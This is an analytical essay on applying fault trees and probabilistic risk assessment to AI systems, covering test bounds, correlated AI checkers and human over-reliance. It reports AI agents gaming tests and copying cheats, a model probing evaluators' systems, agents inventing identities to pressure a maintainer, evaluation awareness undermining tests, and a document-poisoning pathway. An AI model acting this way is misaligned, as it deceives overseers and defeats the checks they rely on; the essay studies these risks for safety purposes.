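When an assessment fails, defenders often say that the analysts did it badly. Rae and colleagues object that this defense works only if somebody can tell good assessments from bad ones. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers includes peer review in its PRA standard, but deciding whether an assessment meets such a standard takes expert judgment, so it is still hard to tell which assessments are good.

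The reply is fair if the analysts broke a rule that existed before the accident and a reviewer could have seen this without knowing an accident would follow. An assessment of Bhopal that treated the safety systems as independent would meet both conditions. Apostolakis says experienced analysts grow more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower, and reviewers can also apply that rule before an accident.

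The reply is weaker for the Air Force's relief valves. An analyst following the handbook would have asked why the backup valve received no command to open, but could have answered "operator error" and stopped there without breaking any clear rule. A reviewer might well have approved the result.

The argument is weaker still for the space shuttle. The early PRA that Apostolakis defends had no formal peer review either, so a lack of review can't distinguish the overoptimistic old studies from it.

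If the accident is the only evidence that an assessment was bad, the claim that the method works becomes unfalsifiable. Any assessment that turns out to have missed a cause counts as bad, so the remaining "good" ones have no known misses by definition.

Researchers could avoid this by having reviewers grade assessments before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose they grade 100, pass 60 and fail 40. Years later, incidents have exposed missed causes in 6 of those that passed and 12 of those that failed:

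missed causes among passes = 6 / 60 = 10%

missed causes among failures = 12 / 40 = 30%

With these invented figures, the reviewers can tell good PRA from bad to some extent, so defenders may fairly discount the 12, but they have to accept the other 6 as failures of the method done well. If the two rates had been equal, "bad PRA" would have meant only "PRA that was followed by an accident".

### What remains in dispute

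Leveson (2004) granted that event-chain models work well for failures of physical components and for relatively simple systems. In 2013 she told the safety engineers' mailing list that the older accident models are a subset of STAMP. If they are, it isn't obvious what the two sides still disagree about.

In the same message, Leveson said that STPA identifies the scenarios that traditional methods find, along with others that those methods can't. A broader theory of accidents doesn't guarantee these results, because an analyst can accept that accidents come from inadequate control and still overlook a stuck valve. The few existing comparisons are not enough to settle whether she is right.

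The other question is whether to estimate probabilities. STAMP includes pump failures among the causes of accidents, but STPA analysts don't calculate how often two pumps will fail together, so an engineer could accept everything in STAMP and still need a fault tree. But Leveson argues in the article on risk matrices that likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy", because most systems now differ significantly from those that supplied the historical data. She suggests in her book that people may understand risk better in some form other than a probability.

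But Leveson still needs some idea of likelihood. In *Safety III* she accepts that engineers won't be able to eliminate or control every cause, and that the people affected must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They can hardly do that without knowing roughly how likely the accident is. Aven makes a similar point about limited resources, which have to go where they do the most good. His rough likelihoods, presented with the evidence, might be enough for the people Leveson expects to decide. Aven also agrees with her, against Hollnagel, on the need to concentrate on what can go wrong. Their positions seem closer to each other than either is to that of a regulator who compares one calculated total with a limit.

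### The same standard for STPA

Defenders of STPA also blame the users when its results disappoint. Leveson did so over the German railway study and over comparisons of STPA beginners with HAZOP experts.

Both objections may be correct. The complaint about beginners is fair, like a complaint that a PRA ignored common causes, because anyone can check a team's experience before seeing its results. Her suggestion that the railway researchers had misunderstood the method is harder to accept, because she did not discuss what they had done. She did say "perhaps", and added that she had not tried the method on railways herself.

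She is less forgiving of the older methods, and did not ask whether the teams that missed the accident scenario in the Electric Power Research Institute's blind trial had done poor work. If a team's miss counts against fault trees, a trained team's miss has to count against STPA too. The fertilizer plant study came close to applying this standard, because inexperience would not have excused its STPA analysts if they had missed the seal gas valve.

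## Can an AI model's harmful behavior be entered in a tree with a probability?

Suppose the owner of the pressure tank replaces the operator with a language model. The model reads the gauges, the maintenance log and messages from staff, and it sends the commands to both relief valves. It is a learned component, meaning that its behavior comes from training and not from a written specification. An analyst can try applying the defenders' answers to Leveson on command faults and on software to this model.

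The event is easy to draw. Let H stand for "the model keeps both valves shut while the pressure is high". The valves obey, so neither has failed, and H is a command fault:

no relief = H or C or (A and B)

H is a minimal cut set by itself. Pipe and valve failures together disable the relief system on about 2 demands in 10,000, so if H occurs more often than that, the model is the main danger to the tank.

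### Faults without a specification

Engineers can check the outputs of ordinary software against its requirements, but nobody has written down the correct outputs of a language model, so someone has to decide which ones count as faults. For the tank, they can decide by the hazard, because shut valves and high pressure are dangerous whatever instructions the model had. Judging outputs by the hazard may even be an advantage, because software can meet requirements that are wrong, as the A320's did at Warsaw.

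When a model has a broader job, the number of faults depends on how a fault is defined. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR had to supply its own definition, which was exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Another evaluator might call that resourceful and so count fewer faults in the same transcripts.

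The worst cases are easier to recognize. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. This behavior is clearly harmful, but few analysts would have listed it in advance.

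Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, object that classical PRA assumes analysts can specify in advance how a system may fail. They think this works for reactors and aircraft but not for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. An analyst can avoid the objection by putting one broad event in the tree, "the model does something harmful". That event includes the invented identities, but it gives a designer no reason to guard against them.

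The analyst also can't break H down into its causes. When an ordinary program controlled the valve, an engineer could read the code, find that it ignored the pressure gauge for a minute after a restart, and correct it. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can identify which of them hold a rule about restarts. So H stays at the bottom of the tree. The *Fault Tree Handbook* allows this, since an analyst may stop at any event for which data are obtainable. But without cut sets below H, the analyst can't see what to repair and has to estimate the probability of H by observing the model.

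The analyst can still divide H by situation, as Garrett and Apostolakis did for software. The model may behave well when the gauges agree and badly when a supervisor sends a message telling it to keep the valves shut. A language model's output, unlike an ordinary program's, is usually partly random, so the same message may produce a safe command on one run and a dangerous one on the next. This makes a probability more natural, but the analyst now has to test each situation more than once.

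### What ten thousand clean trials show

Suppose testers run the model n times and see no harmful command. If the trials are independent, the calculation used for the reactor protection system at Sizewell B, with 95 percent confidence in place of 99, gives an upper bound on p, the chance of a harmful command in any one trial:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3 / n

After 10,000 clean trials the bound is 0.0003, which is nearly good enough for the tank. Engineers could run 15,000 trials on a simulator, and if all were clean, the bound would fall to 0.0002, making H no worse than the pipe and valves. An analyst can therefore defend a probability for a model that has one narrow job and that nobody alters.

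If people use the model ten million times, a rate of 0.0003 would produce 3,000 harmful commands. The true number may be zero, but the clean record can't rule out 3,000. Testers would need 30 million clean trials to lower the bound to one harmful command in ten million uses. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no prior opinion, 10,000 clean trials give about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next ten million will also be clean.

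A record is also only as clean as the check on it. To count cheating in its own evaluations, AISI used a monitor that it had revised several times and tried on cases that people had found by hand. It still treats the counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some. If a monitor catches a fraction d of harmful commands, the bound becomes:

3 / (d × n)

If the monitor catches only half of the harmful commands, the upper bound doubles to 6,000 in ten million uses. The testers have to estimate this fraction from cases they already know about, which are probably easier to catch.

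### Do the tests resemble use?

The bound applies only to inputs like those in the tests. AISI found out how much this can matter when it accidentally misconfigured a hacking test, which made it impossible for any model to solve. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The model might never have tried to get in if the test had worked properly.

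Testers try not to set impossible tasks, but users often set them without knowing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model does something harmful in 1 percent of impossible tasks and in no others, and that one task in 1,000 is impossible in testing, compared with one in 20 in real use.

expected harm in 10,000 tests = 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1

expected harm in ten million uses = 10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5,000

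The model would pass all 10,000 tests about nine times in ten, and then cause more harm than the supposed upper bound of 3,000. Running more of the same tests would not fix this.

METR thinks that even the wording of the prompts in its test software can influence how often a model cheats. Littlewood and Strigini argue that, for digital systems in general, failure-free operation in one context usually supports no claim about another, even a similar one. Unlike a steel beam, which will hold nine tons if it holds ten, a program can handle one case correctly and fail on a similar one.

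Some users also search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of the requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, which leaves 8.5 percent that it didn't refuse. An attacker who made eight such requests, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. The 8.5 percent is a rate per attempt, and most users never make one. To convert it into a rate per use, an analyst would have to know how many attackers there are and how good they will become, neither of which can be learned by testing the model.

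### New versions

Vesely and colleagues' principle is that changing a part changes the system. This usually matters little for pumps, because a new pump resembles the old one, but a new AI model can differ so much from its predecessor that the earlier record is useless.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but the two newer models did in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

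An analyst can also put bounds on these success rates. If Sol had failed all ten attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate would have been 26 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, which puts its rate above 78 percent with the same confidence. The two ranges don't overlap, so even a carefully calculated bound for the older model would have been wrong for the newer one. METR had published its evaluation of Sol only in June.

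These are tests of ability. The models had the task of breaking in, their safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the results are not rates of harmful behavior in public use. But a model can't do a harmful thing that it is unable to do, and the probability of H is therefore a product:

P(H) = P(the model is able) × P(the model does it, if able)

In this case the first factor went from close to zero to close to one within months. Long tasks make such jumps likely. "The Last Ones", an easier network that AISI had used in April, takes 32 steps to complete. If a model completes each step with independent probability s, it completes all of them with probability s³². Raising s from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of finishing from 3 percent to 72 percent. Real steps aren't independent, but a modest gain in skill can still make a model that almost always failed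 succeed most of the time.

An analyst also can't multiply the old rate by a standard factor for progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same two generations on attacks against real software and hardware. The table also includes OpenAI's refusal tests.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy attacks that succeeded | 14% | 63% |
| Medium attacks that succeeded | 15% | 30% |
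| Hard attacks that succeeded | 17% | 39% |
| "Elite" attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks that the model refused | 59% | 91.5% |

Success on easy attacks more than quadrupled and success on medium ones doubled, while elite attacks still failed. Refusals increased, and the share of requests that got through fell to about a fifth. No one could have predicted the change in refusals from the attack results alone.

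People who build these tests professionally also misjudge the pace. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, expected it to last much longer than it did.

Different versions of a model can share a name. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it, and a later version with the same name completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten runs each are too few to show that the later version is better, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. More runs are expensive, though. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million, and the testers would have to pay again for the next version.

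Developers would like to carry some evidence forward from one model to the next. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic also applied this assessment to future models within a stated scope. Nuclear analysts do something similar when they start from the record of a broad class of pumps, but they have decades of data on how much individual pumps differ. The few comparisons available between AI models show that the differences can be enormous.

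### When the model recognizes the test

A pump can't tell a test from an emergency, but a language model sometimes can. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence, so the bound becomes:

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognizes nine in ten tests, only 1,000 of 10,000 clean trials count as evidence, and the upper bound on harmful commands in ten million uses rises from 3,000 to 30,000. If it recognizes every test, the trials give no bound.

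In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. Anthropic has since listed the same possibility among the limits of its work. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a related worry about training. When companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training improved the model's behavior or taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

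Evidence from real use avoids much of this difficulty, because the inputs are real and the model has less reason to think it is being tested. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but would have been less confident if people had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But such evidence arrives only after people have taken the risk, covers only the harm that somebody notices, and comes from a version that the developer will soon replace.

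### Forecasting rare behavior

Clean trials contain more information than the formula uses. A model that almost issued a harmful command a hundred times is more worrying than one that never came close, yet both get the same bound of 3/n. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) use the near misses by estimating, for each query, the probability that the model would respond with the behavior in question, even if it doesn't do so in the test. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries, and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

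Suppose testers find that the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful command. The worst of 1,000 queries has a 1 in a million chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The testers can then estimate, without having seen a harmful command, that the worst of 10 million queries will have a 1 in 100 chance if the trend continues.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of unwanted behavior, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, such as ten million uses from 10,000 trials. The method also does better on the second test than a bare rate, because it identifies the queries with the highest probabilities, which developers can then examine.

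The bound still holds only if the queries resemble real use and the model doesn't change or behave differently under test. A trend also can't reveal a danger that begins abruptly. On the Ariane 4, the value that later overflowed stayed within its limit on every flight, so no smaller error gave a warning. Forecasting across versions is even harder. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk from AI even a few months ahead.

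### What a "low" rating rested on

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its overall judgment on eight main claims rather than on a count of clean trials, and concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. It claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists anyway. The previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

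In a fault tree, these three claims would form an AND gate, because catastrophe by this route requires undetected misalignment, the ability to act covertly, and safeguards that fail. With invented probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3, multiplying them gives 0.00075, or less than 1 in 1,000.

Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that they are independent, but covert ability would affect all of them. A model that is good at concealment can hide its misalignment from its assessors and get past its safeguards. If covert ability raises the chance of undetected misalignment to 0.3 and the chance that safeguards fail to 0.9, the product is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.0135, which is 18 times as high. Leveson's criticism of independence assumptions therefore applies to this kind of argument too, and analysts can answer it in the usual way, by estimating each probability given the others.

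In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the safeguards or on training that makes models behave well. They thought the Risk Report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

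The review was fairly brief, and the three worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's opinion has the form that Aven recommends, a rough likelihood together with a statement of how weak the evidence is. An analyst who entered it in a tree as one small number would lose both that statement and the reason for the estimate, which shows when it needs review. The judgment depends mostly on what the models can't yet do, so it needs review whenever a more capable model replaces them.

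## Can trees represent safeguards made of AI models and the people who oversee them?

Testing can't rule out that the language model will keep the tank's valves shut at the wrong moment, so suppose the owner adds two safeguards. A second model checks each decision before it takes effect, and a supervisor then approves or rejects it. Let H stand, as before, for "the model keeps both valves shut while the pressure is high", K for "the checking model passes that decision" and S for "the supervisor approves it". All three must occur for harm to follow, so the tree needs an AND gate:

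harmful decision takes effect = H and K and S

Its probability is:

P(H) × P(K given H) × P(S given H and K)

Suppose the first model makes a harmful decision on one demand in 1,000. In tests with harmful decisions that engineers wrote, the checker passed one in ten, and the supervisor, working alone, approved one in ten. Multiplying these gives one in 100,000. But in use, the checker will face the decisions that the first model actually gets wrong, which may be the ones that confuse any model. The supervisor may also look less carefully once the checker has found nothing. With invented figures:

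| Dependence | Checker passes | Supervisor approves | Harmful decisions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Between the two models | 5 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Between all three | 5 in 10 | 8 in 10 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Complete | Always | Always | 1 in 1,000 |

The tank's valves and pipe fail to give relief on about one demand in 5,000. The AI adds almost nothing to that if there is no dependence, but it becomes a larger danger than the valves and pipe if there is dependence between all three.

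Some of this dependence is easy to draw. If both models and the supervisor rely on one pressure gauge, a low reading misleads all of them. Let G stand for "the gauge reads low while the pressure is high":

harmful decision takes effect = G or (H and K and S)

A second gauge would help here, but a third model would not. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) likewise argues that AI agents built on different models still fail together if they all use the same faulty evidence, such as a corrupted search index. The tree can express all of this, but finding numbers for K and S is hard.

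### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. In another set, from 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies.

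Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in more capable groups made more similar mistakes.

They also ran a test closer to the tank's checker, in which nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges rated models more favorably when their mistakes resembled the judges' own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67 percent of those from a Llama model that was more often right.

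Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right about 92 percent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models err on exactly the same items. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, accuracy fell to 71 percent and the correlation was 0.60.

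It is less clear whether buying the checker from another company helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another. Pairing a leading model with a small open one made a bigger difference, lowering the correlation to 0.07. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, though, so such a checker would probably raise many false alarms.

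Adding more AI checkers brings little improvement. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. Together, they provided about as much information as two independent judges. The people who labeled the same items were more independent of one another, which is one argument for keeping a person in the chain.

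### From shared errors to a beta factor

An analyst can turn such data into a beta factor. If two models each err with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

P(second errs, given that the first errs) = p + ρ × (1 − p)

Hossain and colleagues' figures of 0.08 and 0.56 give a result of about 0.60, compared with 0.08 if the errors were independent. With the same figures, the formula for the tank's two valves gives a β of about 0.58.

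Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, did a similar calculation for AI models that audit other AI models. They derived a beta factor of about 0.46 from Kohli's panel. They report that the expected range under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, is 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design. They call their figure indicative because Kohli's judges were labeling text rather than auditing.

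The estimated chance that both models are wrong depends heavily on the choice of beta factor. Suppose each model misjudges the tank on one demand in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in a million demands. With a beta factor of 0.58, both are wrong about once in 1,700 demands, so the checker stops only about four in ten of the first model's errors.

But the analyst has then applied a figure measured on errors that occur 8 percent of the time to errors that occur 0.1 percent of the time. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the overlap depends on how difficulty varies across inputs, and it may vary differently across the tank's pressure readings than across benchmark questions. Rare errors could overlap more or less than common ones. Some of the measured overlap may also come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models will all be marked wrong on any question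 where the key is wrong.

One small trial found less overlap between models' failures than chance would predict. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) used something much like a fault tree, with a beta factor and a voting step that can fail, to represent three language models that read hazard statements from chemical records and vote on the result. On substances with several hazard statements, the best model never failed in 70 runs, while the other two failed in 7 of 69 and 30 of 70. If their failures were independent, the two weaker models should have outvoted the best one about three times, but the vote failed only once. The trial covered only nine substances, so it can't show that dependence is generally low, but it does show why an analyst should measure the overlap on the task at hand.

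A figure for pairs also gives little information about how larger groups fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. Reliability engineers have the same difficulty. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares mathematical models of a 30-part system that share one pairwise beta factor. In the most strongly dependent case, the average number of parts that fail together at the first failure ranges from 2 to 15, depending on the model.

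Most of these studies also compare models that answer the same question, whereas a checker reviews another model's answer. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) sets out a theory for chains of AI checkers but describes measurements on real generator-checker pairs as still in progress.

Deliberate errors are the most serious gap. A model trying to get a harmful decision past the checker will choose one it expects the checker to pass. The rate at which two models make the same unintentional mistake doesn't limit how often this works. An analyst who can't rule out such behavior should set β to 1.

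### Cheating that spreads

A beta factor has no term for one component changing how another behaves. A pump that breaks down may overload its neighbor, and an analyst can include that in a tree, but the overload doesn't give the neighbor a new way to fail.

AI agents can do something close to this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the test, but agents could report the fault instead. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

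Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. That comparison alone doesn't prove that cheating spreads, because agents facing the same problem might cheat for the same reason. The smaller experiments are stronger evidence because Vaid changed only what the agents saw in them.

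For two agents working in turn, an event tree can represent the effect. The first agent cheats with probability 0.07. If the system accepts the work, the second then cheats with probability 0.94:

P(both cheat) = 0.07 × 0.94 = 0.066

If the two events had been independent, the probability of both would have been 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.005. With 256 agents over several rounds, the possible histories are far too many to draw as a tree, so the analyst would need a simulation like those in dynamic PRA. The simulation would need a rule for how agents respond to one another, and the responses varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

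Another of Vaid's results fits poorly with the AND gate. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, which would make it an excellent safeguard in a fault tree. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record also cheated, although the record nearly always marked it as rejected. A tree in which a rejected cheat has no further effect would leave out these later cheats. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

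Vaid also found an ordinary shared cause. One sentence in the instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68, even though they had no teammate's work to copy. An analyst who knew about that sentence could put it in the tree under every agent that receives it.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for any other system, but they show that testing agents alone can give much lower figures than testing the same agents together.

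### When each agent leaves safety to the others

An agent can also become less careful because it has colleagues. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They instructed the agents to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, although no program could do both. When the agents were copies of Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.

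Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed. In a statistical analysis across models, these three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents. On a second task, recommending news articles, they explained less of the difference, and the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points. All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family.

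This pattern fits Leveson's critique. Each agent did its part as instructed, but nobody looked after the safety of the whole system, much like the separate groups who made decisions about the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down what safety required. STPA analysts would ask early who has that responsibility, because they begin by drawing the control structure.

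A fault tree can give a misleading answer here. Adding an event under an AND gate always lowers the calculated probability, or at worst leaves it the same, provided that the other probabilities don't change. Suppose the tank's model makes a harmful decision once in 1,000 demands when it works alone. With a checker behind it, it takes less care and makes one in 100, and the checker misses a fifth of them:

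0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

The safeguard has doubled the risk, but an analyst who kept the old figure of 0.001 would have calculated 0.0002 and reported a fivefold improvement. To avoid this mistake, the owner has to test the first model with the checker in place. An agent may also interfere with a safeguard directly, and then the initiating event and the barrier against it are not independent.

### Do HRA data apply to a person approving AI output?

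Recent experiments suggest that SPAR-H's nominal figure of 0.01 for a wrong diagnosis would often be far too low a value for S when someone is reviewing a plausible wrong answer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then let them revise their answers after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. The system raised overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. This happened in 15 of the 23 cases where at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where none did.

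These results fit ATHEANA's formula for error-forcing contexts:

P(gives in) = (23/48) × (15/23) + (25/48) × (2/25) = 17/48, or about 0.35

Nearly nine-tenths of the total comes from misleading sources. So this part of HRA applies here too, and an experiment has supplied figures that ATHEANA analysts usually get from experts. SPAR-H could also come close to the measured rate if the analyst treated the physician's error as dependent on the system's. Its "high" level of dependence gives a probability of about 0.5, compared with the 0.65 that Chanda and colleagues measured when the sources seemed supportive. Both measured rates are based on about two dozen cases.

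Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they divide by all cases, including the many in which the AI was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 percent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI help in only 0.6 percent of observations. By the same method, Chanda and colleagues' rate would be 17 out of 736 decisions, or 2.3 percent. The AND gate needs the probability that the supervisor approves a decision that is already harmful, so an analyst who entered one of these lower rates would count the AI's accuracy twice.

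The standard multipliers, such as SPAR-H's factor of ten for barely adequate time, may also need to be measured again. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often pathologists gave in to wrong advice, but it did make their errors larger.

Another difficulty is that the supervisor reviews decisions after the checker does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people oversee a coding agent. Participants readily spotted faulty work when a visible check failed, but when the defect was silent and the checks passed, they often missed it and remained highly confident. If the tank's checker blocks every decision it recognizes as harmful, the only harmful decisions that reach the supervisor are ones it has approved. Its approval is then misleading, like the "open" light on the Air Force's relief valve.

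Experience and better displays don't necessarily solve this. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy. Asking people for help only when the AI is unsure also has limits. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, people still adopted its suggestion 61 percent of the time when it was wrong.

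A supervisor's error rate may also change over time. Several people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about everyday AI use said they checked less once a system had proved reliable. A supervisor who has approved 999 good decisions in a row may be less likely to reject the next one if it is bad, and an error probability measured in a one-hour experiment would not reflect that change.

The tank's owner could measure S on the job by planting known harmful decisions in the supervisor's normal work on a simulator, using only decisions that the checker has already passed. If the supervisor approved 30 out of 100, the estimate of S would be about 0.3 for that person working with that checker. The owner would have to repeat the test after changing either model, and the test would cover only the kinds of harmful decision that somebody had thought to plant.

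## How do existing AI risk models answer the critique?

The pressure tank's language model is used for one task, and its owner knows which outcome to prevent. The developer of a general-purpose model has no defined list of outcomes to prevent, because customers may use the model to diagnose patients, write software for a power grid or plan a theft. Since 2025 researchers have tried to assess general-purpose models anyway, some by adapting PRA and others by applying STPA.

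### PRA as a workbook

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues turned PRA into a workbook that assessors fill in. They accept part of the critique, writing that engineers can't split an AI model into small mechanical parts with known failure rates and that the model may fail in ways no standard diagram contains. Their assessors therefore start from the system's properties instead of its components.

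1. **Find hazards.** Assessors go through a taxonomy with four categories: capabilities, knowledge of dangerous subjects, "affordances" such as access to tools, and the parts of the world that could suffer harm. They take one item at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look both for harm from doing something badly and for harm from doing it well.

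2. **Trace pathways.** They work forwards from a property to a harm, with event trees if they like, and backwards from a harm to its causes, with fault trees. In one example, an attacker plants a doctored document among the files that an AI agent consults. The agent later retrieves it, acts on the misleading contents and forwards private data to an outsider.

3. **Consider interactions.** A matrix prompts assessors to ask how pairs of properties might combine. A separate list of "propagation operators" describes how harm spreads, for instance when many hospitals rely on similar biased models.

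4. **Assign likelihoods.** Assessors split each pathway into steps and estimate each step given the ones before it. A simple case is:

   P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

They place the result in one of eight bands, each a factor of ten wide, or in a ninth for events that are practically impossible. A table combines this band with one of six severity levels to give a risk level from 0 to 9.

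Suppose the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 1 in 2,000. If the harm is 700 deaths, which counts as "severe", the risk level is 4.

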